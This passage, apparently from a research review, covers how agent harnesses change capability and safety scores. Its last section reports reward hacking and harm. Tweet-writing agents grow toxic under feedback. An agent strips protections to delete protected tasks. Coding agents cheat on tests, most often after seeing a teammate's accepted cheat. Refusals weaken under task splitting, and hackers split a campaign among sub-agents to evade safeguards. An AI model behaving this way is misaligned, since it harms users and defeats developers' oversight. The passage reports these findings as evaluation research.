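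Gai and colleagues also prove that some harnesses perform computations that a certain class of models cannot. One example is finding out whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets. The model only determines whether a street leads directly from one place to another. The harness keeps a list of the places it has reached and queries the model about the streets leaving them until it finds the destination or has no places left to check. On a map with N places, this takes at most N² queries.

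A transformer, the usual type of language model, has a fixed number of layers. In a single pass, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that certain fixed-depth circuits can solve. Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no such transformer can answer the route question correctly for every map in one pass, or even after written reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

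This result concerns maps of unlimited size, so a large enough model might still handle every map that matters in practice. Longer reasoning can also get around the limit. The model cannot find routes alone, but the combined system is easy to predict because it finds every route if the model answers correctly about single streets.

Another experiment tested a harness without a checker on competition mathematics. The harness had a language model with 1.7 billion parameters write several solutions and combine them into new ones. With 85 calls, the model solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% in one ordinary attempt. A student model of the same size levelled off near 36%, while a student with four billion parameters surpassed the harness. Repeated calls can therefore make up for a smaller model, at least on these problems. The benefit also depends on the model, since a specialised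 mathematics model with four billion parameters showed no clear gain from up to seven calls.

### What a replayed transcript tests

A replay test measures the π(aₜ | hₜ) term of the trajectory formula for a history that another run produced. It does not measure how often the model would reach that point or what would happen after its answer.

If a model would choose a different action from the recording at 5% of steps, only about 36% of its own runs would still match the recording after 20 steps. The other runs would contain histories that the test never covers. Some would be worse than the recording, but others might reach the same goal equally well.

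Replay can therefore underestimate an agent. *UItron* (2025) reports that agents operating phone apps score higher in live use than on recordings. On a recording, an agent fails the whole task if one step differs from the reference solution, but in live use it can complete the task another way. *DigiData* (2025), a similar project, found that accuracy on recorded steps was a much weaker guide to an agent's quality than an AI judge's assessment of whether the agent had completed the task.

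Recordings are still useful for some purposes, such as training. Liao and colleagues trained smaller models to choose actions within the recorded runs of larger ones. Their method needed no tool calls during training and generated each practice run at least four times faster than a live environment. These models performed as well as or better than models trained in the live environment. The researchers emphasised the early steps of each recording, where the smaller model's own history would have differed least from the recorded one.

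An evaluator can also replay only the environment's recorded responses and let the model write its own actions, as Li and colleagues did with the user's messages. The history then includes the model's own actions, but a recorded response may reply to something the model never wrote. Li and colleagues therefore exclude any effect that depends on the user adapting to a changed answer.

### How well the biological comparison fits

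An AI agent and its environment form a loop like the one in Beer's equations. However, the agent's lasting state is in the context and files that the harness keeps, and the model is part of the rule that updates them. Unlike an isolated nerve cord, which can keep producing a rhythm, a model does nothing until software calls it. During a call, the model reads its own output token by token, so a long piece of reasoning is itself a small loop.

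This difference affects what replay can show. In Aguilera and colleagues' replay control, the copy's internal state might not fit the recorded input. But a language model given a complete recorded history has no separate internal state that could conflict with it.

The timing of feedback also differs. An insect's leg receives feedback from the ground while it is still pushing, whereas an agent's model usually reads the result of a command only after the command finishes. The environment can also change while the model is working. For example, another user can edit a file while the model is still working out what to do with it.

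Text carries little information compared with the continuous forces on a body. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a message of 1,000 tokens carries at most about two kilobytes. An evaluator can therefore save everything the model has read, restore it exactly and continue from the same point a hundred times. If the evaluator can also copy the environment, they can change one message and observe its effect on the rest of the run. Biologists cannot do this with a living animal, so the difficulty of studying a brain in isolation does not fully apply to language models.

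The comparison fits memory files better. They change slowly and affect the model's responses in later runs, even though its weights stay fixed. For a short test, an evaluator can hold them constant and treat them as a parameter, like the slope under the passive walker. After months of use, the files may be very different, and a test that started with an empty memory folder covers only one setting of that parameter.

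## How much the harness changes capability scores

An evaluator can measure the effect of a harness by running the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses. In published comparisons, the score sometimes changes by less than one percentage point and sometimes by nearly fifty. A change that large can move the conclusion from "this model can't do the task" to "it usually can", so a developer who has tried only one harness needs to know how likely such a change is and whether separate tests could have predicted it.

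### Three harnesses on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it answers. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. The three-role harness divides the work among a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress. Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times in each harness.

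The largest effect was on Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 84% of Level 2 questions correctly in the three-role harness and 56% in ReAct. These figures exclude attempts that were interrupted when Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read. This fault occurred mostly in the two harnesses with a planner, and about 18% of Opus's Level 2 attempts in the three-role harness never finished. Counting interrupted attempts as wrong answers shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. Neither figure is quite right, because the model might have answered some of the interrupted questions correctly, but leaving them out may exclude harder questions than average, since the fault occurred when the model fetched web pages.

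The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, interrupted attempts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Even three equally good harnesses would show some gap between the best and worst scores, because the scores are noisy. With 258 attempts and a success rate of 80%, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to about four points. The figures for GPT-5.5 are therefore weak evidence that the harness affected its score.

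ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so part of Opus's gain may come from the tools rather than the planning and reviewing. The other two harnesses had identical tools, but on Level 2 Gemini scored 86% with the planner-then-executor harness and 75% with the three-role harness. The fault did not affect these scores, so the way a harness organises the work can matter even when the tools stay the same.

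Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Within the Claude family, this held on Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three models, to 3 for Opus, the strongest, but on Level 2 Opus had the largest gap. This is possibly because a strong model answers most easy questions correctly in any harness, while hard questions leave room for a better harness to help. However, Starace departed from the original plan by turning off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. A model that reasons at length before acting may need less help from a separate planner, so the prediction might still hold for models as people usually run them.

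### When the pairing matters

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to fix problems that people reported in real open-source software. One harness, SWE-agent, was built for editing code. The other was a generalist that used the same general-purpose tools on every benchmark. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores below come from the leaderboard's page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, because the paper doesn't include that model.

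| Model and reasoning setting | SWE-agent | Generalist harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| o4-mini, low | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 54% | 46% | 8 |

We can describe each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction effect

If the interaction effects were all zero, switching harnesses would change every model's score by the same amount, and an evaluator could predict a score without running the test. Sonnet 4.5 lost 34 points in the generalist harness, so GPT-5 should have fallen from 46% to 12%, and it did. The same drop would put both o4-mini and Opus 4.1 at 20%, but o4-mini scored 6% and Opus 4.1 scored 46%, so the effect of the harness depended on the model.

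Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses, so someone choosing between the two models would make the same choice with either harness. But a harness change that shifts both models' scores equally can still alter a safety decision based on an absolute threshold. If a regulator's threshold for concern were 50%, Sonnet 4.5 would exceed it in SWE-agent and fall below it in the generalist harness.

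Most of these scores come from a single run on 50 tasks, so small interactions between model and harness are hard to detect. The leaderboard page reports that two runs of Opus 4.1 in the same harness scored 54% and 68%. The standard error of the difference between two drops in the table is about 12 points, so o4-mini's extra 14 points might be chance. The 40-point difference between the drops for o4-mini and Opus 4.1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

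Whether a harness affects one model more than another can also depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of each model's successes. With the generalist harness, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lost the same number of points, but Sonnet 4.5 lost half of its successes while GPT-5 lost about three quarters.

The better harness can differ from one model to another, and such a reversal doesn't depend on the scoring scale. Kapoor and colleagues also ran agents on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, using the harnesses SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.3% and 38.3%. The two models' average was 35.3% in SeeAct and 35.2% in Browser-Use, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would conclude that the choice of harness was unimportant. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5 would have picked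 SeeAct for both models, and Claude would have scored ten points lower than in Browser-Use.

Tools do not always help. On SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, o4-mini with low reasoning solved six (9.2%) when Kapoor and colleagues prompted it for an answer without tools. It solved three (4.6%) in a harness with a Python interpreter and Wikipedia search, which cost $46 instead of $2. With so few problems solved, the decline may be chance, and another model, o3, did better in the harness. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a test with tools gives an upper bound on what the model can do without them.

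### One model, several routes

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used CORE-Bench v1.1 to examine how harnesses change the way a model works. Each of the benchmark's 39 tasks requires the agent to run the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. GPT-5.4, with medium reasoning, succeeded on 94.9% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex CLI and on 51.3% when run in CORE-Agent, a harness designed for this benchmark.

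Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code, its own developer's harness, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad harness. One task shows how the difference between models could arise. CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 replaced the links, ran the code and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 didn't repair the links, but searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 hit a different problem on the same task, a crash caused by an overly long file path, and fixed it by changing one setting.

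The same model also found its answers differently depending on the harness. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read the answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading a figure succeeded 93% of the time after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when an agent fell back on it after abandoning the code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute much of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to such fallbacks. Agents in Codex CLI repaired the original code directly in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Across harnesses, direct repairs succeeded 95% of the time and complete rewrites 68%, although agents may have resorted to rewriting on the harder tasks.

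Equal scores can hide these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. It failed seven tasks in each, but only one task was the same. Nadgir and colleagues found that the model solved every task in at least one of the harnesses they tried. Some of this variation is probably luck, since two runs in the same harness also differ, and they repeated runs only in Codex CLI. But a failure in one harness was clearly poor evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

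### Small differences between coding harnesses

The evidence for small effects comes mainly from coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 software tasks. The simplest harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

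| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, of 51 (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 29, 21, 32 |

The choice of harness hardly changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points overall. On the 51 tasks that the researchers had selected as hard, Inkling's score varied by 11 tasks, or about 22 points. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly every task in this benchmark, so even a much better harness could have raised their scores by only a few points. Their results don't show how much the harness would matter on tasks at the edge of their abilities.

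Stable averages also hid some changes in which tasks the models solved. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in mini-swe-agent that it failed in Pi, and 21 in Pi that it failed in mini-swe-agent, a net difference of six. One counted attempt per task in each harness is too few to tell how many of these changes the harness caused.

Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page that collects benchmark results, shows similar results for several models on the full SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% in SWE-agent, 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 74.6% in OpenHands, a range of 7.6 points. The slightly newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2%, 77.8% and 79%, a range of 1.2 points.

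This could mean that newer models depend less on the harness, but Opus is also a larger class of model than Sonnet, so the comparison doesn't separate age from size. Among the models with all three scores, Qwen3-Coder-Next had the smallest range, at 0.7 points, even though it was less accurate than either Claude model. Overall ability therefore doesn't seem to determine how sensitive a model is to the harness.

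### What a variance share measures

Dan and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the variance in their results. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between individual tasks and runs that they could not assign to any of these. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* seems to report the opposite. In a test of three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

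Much of the contrast comes from the studies' different denominators. Dan and colleagues divided by the variance of individual outcomes, each of which is a success or a failure. Suppose one harness gives a success rate of 45% and another gives 55%. Each is 5 points from the average, so the harness contributes a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025. A single outcome with a 50% chance of success has a variance of 0.25, so the ten-point difference between harnesses explains just 1% of the variance.

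*Stop Comparing* used the variance of average scores, in which much of the luck on individual tasks cancels out. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, which would be only about 0.7% of the variance by the measure Dan and colleagues used. A share of 0.3% can therefore make the harness seem much less important than it is.

We can put the comparisons on the same scale by using only the variance of the average scores. The leaderboard calculation covers the 12 model settings in the paper's comparison of SWE-agent with the generalist harness.

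| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, three models in three harnesses | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 12 model settings in two harnesses | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, three models in three harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The interaction column includes some chance variation. For the leaderboard, we would expect chance to account for at most about a fifth of it.

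The results still disagree on this scale, largely because the studies compared different things. *Stop Comparing* used three models with similar scores on a public coding ranking, so the choice of model could explain little of the variation in its results. One of its harnesses was also deliberately minimal, with no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long context. Dan and colleagues compared three ordinary coding harnesses, and one of their models was about eight points weaker than the others. Adding a very weak model to any of these studies would increase the share of variation due to the model, as adding a very poor harness would for the harness. Neither result therefore shows how much the harness matters in general.

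### Whether harnesses rank models in the same order

A buyer who wants the best model may not care about the exact scores as long as the ranking is stable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings agree across harnesses for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. When a benchmark has many tasks, their measure is roughly

agreement = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)]

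where V(model) is the variance of the models' average ability across harnesses and V(interaction) is the variance that comes from particular pairings. A value of 1 means that the harnesses agree perfectly. The harness effect itself doesn't appear, because raising every model's score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, an earlier version of the benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues used. A value of 0.151 means the pairings contributed five to six times as much variance as the models did. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

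Adding tasks wouldn't make model rankings much more reliable, because a model that happens to suit a harness keeps its advantage however many similar tasks an evaluator adds. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The benchmarks ranked configured systems much more reliably, with scores between 0.935 and 0.994, because the fit between a model and its harness is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

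Model rankings can differ between harnesses because different harnesses favour different models, or because the models are about equally good and small disturbances decide their order. *Stop Comparing* reports that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Random rankings would produce 4.5 reversals on average. Within each harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points. The study therefore gives good evidence that the harness changed the scores, but little evidence that it changed which model was best.

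High agreement on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a stable order for every pair of models either. CORE-Bench Hard had the most stable ranking in Hardy and colleagues' analysis, yet Nadgir and colleagues' results on the revised version include a large reversal. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 84.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 82.1%. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 49 points below Opus 4.6. Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to estimate reliability again whenever the set of models changes.

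Rankings may be more stable in larger samples. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the harness changed, predictions of exact scores became less accurate, but the order of the agents remained stable. Stable rankings would help more with choosing a model than with checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

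### Why the studies disagree

The size of the score difference between two harnesses probably depends most on the quality of the weaker one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34 points lower in the generalist harness than in SWE-agent on the 50-task set, but its scores in three coding harnesses on the full benchmark were within 7.6 points of each other. Once a harness lets the model read files, edit them and run tests without trouble, further improvements seem to raise scores less.

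Some poor results come from faults that an evaluator could fix. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into obstacles such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Even in Dan and colleagues' study, where the harnesses differed little, Pi and OpenCode supplied a different version of a software component than the grader used, which caused 13 failures. Such faults lower the configured system's score but reveal little about the model's abilities or what a competent user could get from it.

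The harness's effect on scores depends on the type of task, because some tasks require the harness to do more. For coding, a command line already gives the model text it can read and commands it can run, and mini-swe-agent does well with little else. For websites, the harness's developers have to choose how to present the page to the model. SeeAct relies on screenshots, so it tests how well a model interprets images and plans. CORE-Bench gives agents a choice between reading figures and reading the output of code, and the choice affected their success. We should expect the harness's effect to vary more between models on such tasks, because models differ in how well they handle each kind of input.

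Limits on time and spending can turn a difference in efficiency into a difference in score. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and set no limit on the number of steps. Kimi K3 was nearly as accurate in Pi as in mini-swe-agent, and used 1.3 million tokens per solved task instead of 2.6 million. With a strict limit on tokens, mini-swe-agent would probably have scored lower than Pi. *Stop Comparing* allowed only 50 steps per task, which puts a harness that wastes steps at a disadvantage. The leaderboard's generalist harness usually cost less to run than the specialised ones, so some of its lower accuracy may come from doing less work.

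But spending more doesn't guarantee a better score. In Starace's study, Gemini with the planner-then-executor harness had the highest accuracy on Level 2 and the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.23. The most expensive combination, Sonnet with the three-role harness, cost $1.20.

Developers may also train a model in their own harness, which teaches it the format of that harness's tools. This could explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent. But Opus 4.6 solved three fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so a developer's own harness is not always the best one. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training a model in one harness and then comparing it in several. Engineers can also tune a harness to a model. *Stop Comparing* describes a harness tuned this way that gave a lower score when engineers paired it with a different model.

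The amount of tuning is a source of disagreement. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time on harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Differences between the models' scores therefore partly reflect how much work went into each harness.

Similar scores across existing harnesses do not show that a model has reached its limit, because the harnesses may all lack the same useful feature. *Stop Comparing* cites an experiment in which an automated process repeatedly revised a harness for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with the same model. A developer who had tested several versions of the original harness and found their scores within a point of each other could not have predicted that gain from those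 results.

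## Harmful behaviour that appears with feedback, tools or other agents

A better harness usually lets an agent do more work and more damage. But safety also depends on how a system tends to behave, and running a model in a harness can change its behaviour without adding any ability. The extra risk can come from added access, a changed context or feedback, and each needs a different test.

Added access gives a model's outputs new consequences. A command to delete a customer database leaves the data intact when a chatbot without tools writes it, but erases the data when a harness runs it, even if the model was equally likely to write the command in both cases. In the formula for the probability of a run, access changes q, the way the environment responds to an action.

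A changed context alters what the model reads before it responds. The harness may add an instruction, split a question into pieces or insert another agent's work. The function π then takes a different history as input, and the change need not result from anything the model did.

When a model receives feedback, its actions affect its next input, so its behaviour can shift further at each step. Only feedback produces the kind of dynamics described in the biological argument.

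An evaluator can partly assess the effect of added access by listing the agent's permissions and checking what the model's commands would do with them. To assess the effect of a changed context, the evaluator can show the model the new text and grade a single answer. The effect of feedback is harder to assess from a single answer, because the relevant text may not exist until a run produces it.

Real incidents tend to mix these risks. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and a group of hackers who divided a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get around safeguards. The hackers' agents needed access to attack anything, but dividing the campaign also changed their context, since each sub-agent presumably saw only part of the plan. Anderson concludes that safety properties often fail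 to carry over from individual agents to groups. The incidents show that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out which factor is responsible.

### Safety scores when the harness rewrites the question

Gringras (2026) ran the largest controlled study of changed context, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether a model relies on social stereotypes, repeats common misconceptions, agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, and can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

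Each model answered in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it received the question and replied. In ReAct, it could also reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching its own prompt. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model reviewed the draft, and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered these without seeing the original question, and a final call combined the answers.

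The table shows the share of safe answers in the direct configuration and the change in percentage points with each harness.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
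| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gemini's direct score looks better than it should, because it leaves out the benchmark on agreeing with users, which was the hardest for the other models. On average, ReAct and the critic stayed within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, but it hardly affected Gemini and Llama.

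Averages across models can also hide large changes. On the benchmark about agreeing with users, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. But Opus went from resisting the user's opinion in 49.0% of answers to 32.2%, while Llama went from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras then tested whether the form of the question mattered. Five models answered 220 questions in two versions, one multiple-choice and one open-ended.

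| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than ReAct or the critic did on average. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge marked the open-ended ones.

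The format result matters for the harness result because map-reduce changes the question format partway through. In half of the 150 map-reduce runs Gringras inspected, the original question had recognisable answer options, but these almost never reached the calls that answered the sub-questions. Those calls were in effect answering open-ended questions in a multiple-choice test.

The format may not explain the whole drop. Open answers scored higher on stereotypes and misconceptions, while map-reduce lowered the scores on both. This is probably because the final call in map-reduce still has to choose one of the original options, using answers written without them. A sensible open answer may match none of the options or seem to support the wrong one.

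Gringras tested this more directly by putting the options back into every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them, for 200 of the questions about stereotypes and misconceptions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. For most of these models, much of the apparent loss of safety came from leaving out text that the model needed to answer, though the added instruction may also have helped.

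The wording of a harness's internal instructions also affects scores. In another experiment, Gringras used harnesses that made the same four calls and differed only in how forcefully they instructed the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed scores on the stereotype benchmark by less than four points. The most forceful version lowered them for all six models, by between 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. On questions where the passage contained the answer, the models replied much more often that they could not tell, so the lower scores partly reflected excessive caution. By contrast, DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% in map-reduce, a real failure of the kind the benchmark is meant to detect.

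Map-reduce can also weaken refusals. Llama refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when asked directly, but 83.2% in map-reduce. The hackers in Anderson's account achieved a stronger version of this effect by dividing up their campaign.

None of these harnesses put the model in an environment that could respond to its actions. ReAct's tools couldn't reach anything outside the prompt, and the model used one in only about a quarter of runs, so the small ReAct effect is weak evidence about agents with a browser or a command line. The study does establish that a safety score can depend heavily on context. An evaluator could find most of these effects by giving the model the same sub-questions and instructions the harness would.

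### One instruction, three models

The same instruction can also affect models very differently. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 15 medical, legal and technical questions, each with four system prompts (standing instructions that the harness places before the user's message), which gave 180 transcripts. One of the four prompts told the model to help the user check its answer. Two people who did not know which prompt had produced which transcript rated the model's help with checking from 0 to 2. The table covers the 12 questions that left out information the model needed.

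| Model | Plain prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

With the verification prompt, all 12 of Claude's answers received the top rating. GPT-4o's average rating didn't change, and Llama's fell, though the differences between prompts for Llama could be due to chance. This is an interaction effect like those in the capability scores: the prompt's effect depended on the model, so the benefit measured on Claude would not have predicted the results for the other two.

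The GPT-4o result is less certain because the paper also includes an illustrative conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which a verification prompt leads GPT-4o to state its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. Whether GPT-4o ignores such prompts may therefore depend on the question or on how the model receives the prompt. The ratings measure how well an answer supports checking, which is related to safety, but they do not measure harm.

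Vishwarupe and colleagues describe deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding and the deployment context, and argue that testing the model alone cannot determine it. They are right if the evaluator uses only one prompt. But their experiment changed only the prompt, so an evaluator who knew which prompt a company planned to use could have learned the same thing from single answers.

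### Drifting towards a goal

Reward hacking usually means that a model rewarded in training for doing well on a measure, such as passing software tests, learns a strategy that scores highly but isn't what its developers intended (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes a version that needs no training. The model's weights stay fixed, and it pursues the measure by responding to feedback within its context.

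Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, put the idea into symbols. Let τ₁ be the run after its first action and τₜ the run after action t. Let Rₕ be how helpful a person would judge the run to be for the stated goal, and Rₛ how safe. In-context reward hacking occurs when

Rₕ(τₜ) > Rₕ(τ₁) and Rₛ(τₜ) < Rₛ(τ₁)

so the agent gets better at its task and more harmful at the same time.

Pan and colleagues distinguished two ways this can happen. In one, output refinement, the model keeps revising its work in response to feedback. Their main example was an agent that wrote tweets and tried to increase engagement. It could see its earlier tweets, so each new version built on the last. As GPT-4 made the tweets more engaging, they also became more toxic, though nobody had asked for toxic tweets.

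In policy refinement, the model changes its strategy after something goes wrong. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to delete a list of tasks, some of which are protected. When the agent reaches a protected task, it tries to remove the protection so that it can finish. An agent that never met the obstacle would have no reason to do this.

Pan and colleagues concluded that tests on fixed datasets miss these effects. A test that marks a single answer, such as one tweet, must miss them, because they are defined by comparing a later stage of the run with the first, and such a test never reaches a later stage.

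An evaluator could get around this by showing the model an earlier tweet with its engagement figures and asking for one revision. But the effect of a single revision may be too small to detect easily. Suppose each revision raises a toxicity score by 0.02 on average, while individual tweets vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1. The evaluator would need about 200 pairs of tweets for the average rise to reach twice its standard error. Over ten revisions the expected rise accumulates to 0.2, which is more harmful and, by the same standard, would take only two complete runs to detect.

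Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1 405B. Random fluctuation alone would make toxicity rise in about half of the runs, so the evidence from GPT-3.5 is much weaker than that from Llama. The engagement scores came from another language model rather than from real readers, so the agents may have learned what a model scores highly.

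In the same researchers' policy-refinement experiment, agents using tools in simulated environments behaved unsafely in 22% to 33% of runs. This count doesn't separate behaviour that developed through feedback from mistakes the agent would have made at its first step. When GPT-4 had to list the relevant safety constraints before starting the task, toxicity rose in only 42% of runs. Feedback drove the rise in toxicity, but changing the initial context made it less frequent.

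All four of those models are now old, as is GPT-4o, in which *Honesty to Subterfuge* found a similar effect. GPT-4o gamed tasks after repeatedly reflecting on its attempts, without any training on such tasks. *COBALT* (2026) gave code-writing models incorrect test results as feedback and reported considerable in-context reward hacking, even in the latest models at the time.

The effect of feedback alone seems to be smaller when the instructions clearly forbid the shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code for particular test inputs and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could run the tests, see the failure and try again, with up to 20 tool calls. Only four of the 60 agents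 that worked alone, using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheated.

Feedback can also change a model's weights if developers train on it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. An ordinary test of the trained model could detect this change because it persists after training, whereas the tweet agent's drift disappears when the harness clears its context.

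### Cheating among teammates

Vaid's test of lone agents already coupled the model with its tools and environment, and it suggested that the agents seldom cheated. They cheated more often when they worked with other agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in all, mainly to test what happens when an agent can see that a teammate has cheated. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance.

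In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked on a problem for three rounds. A shared file contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty, and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

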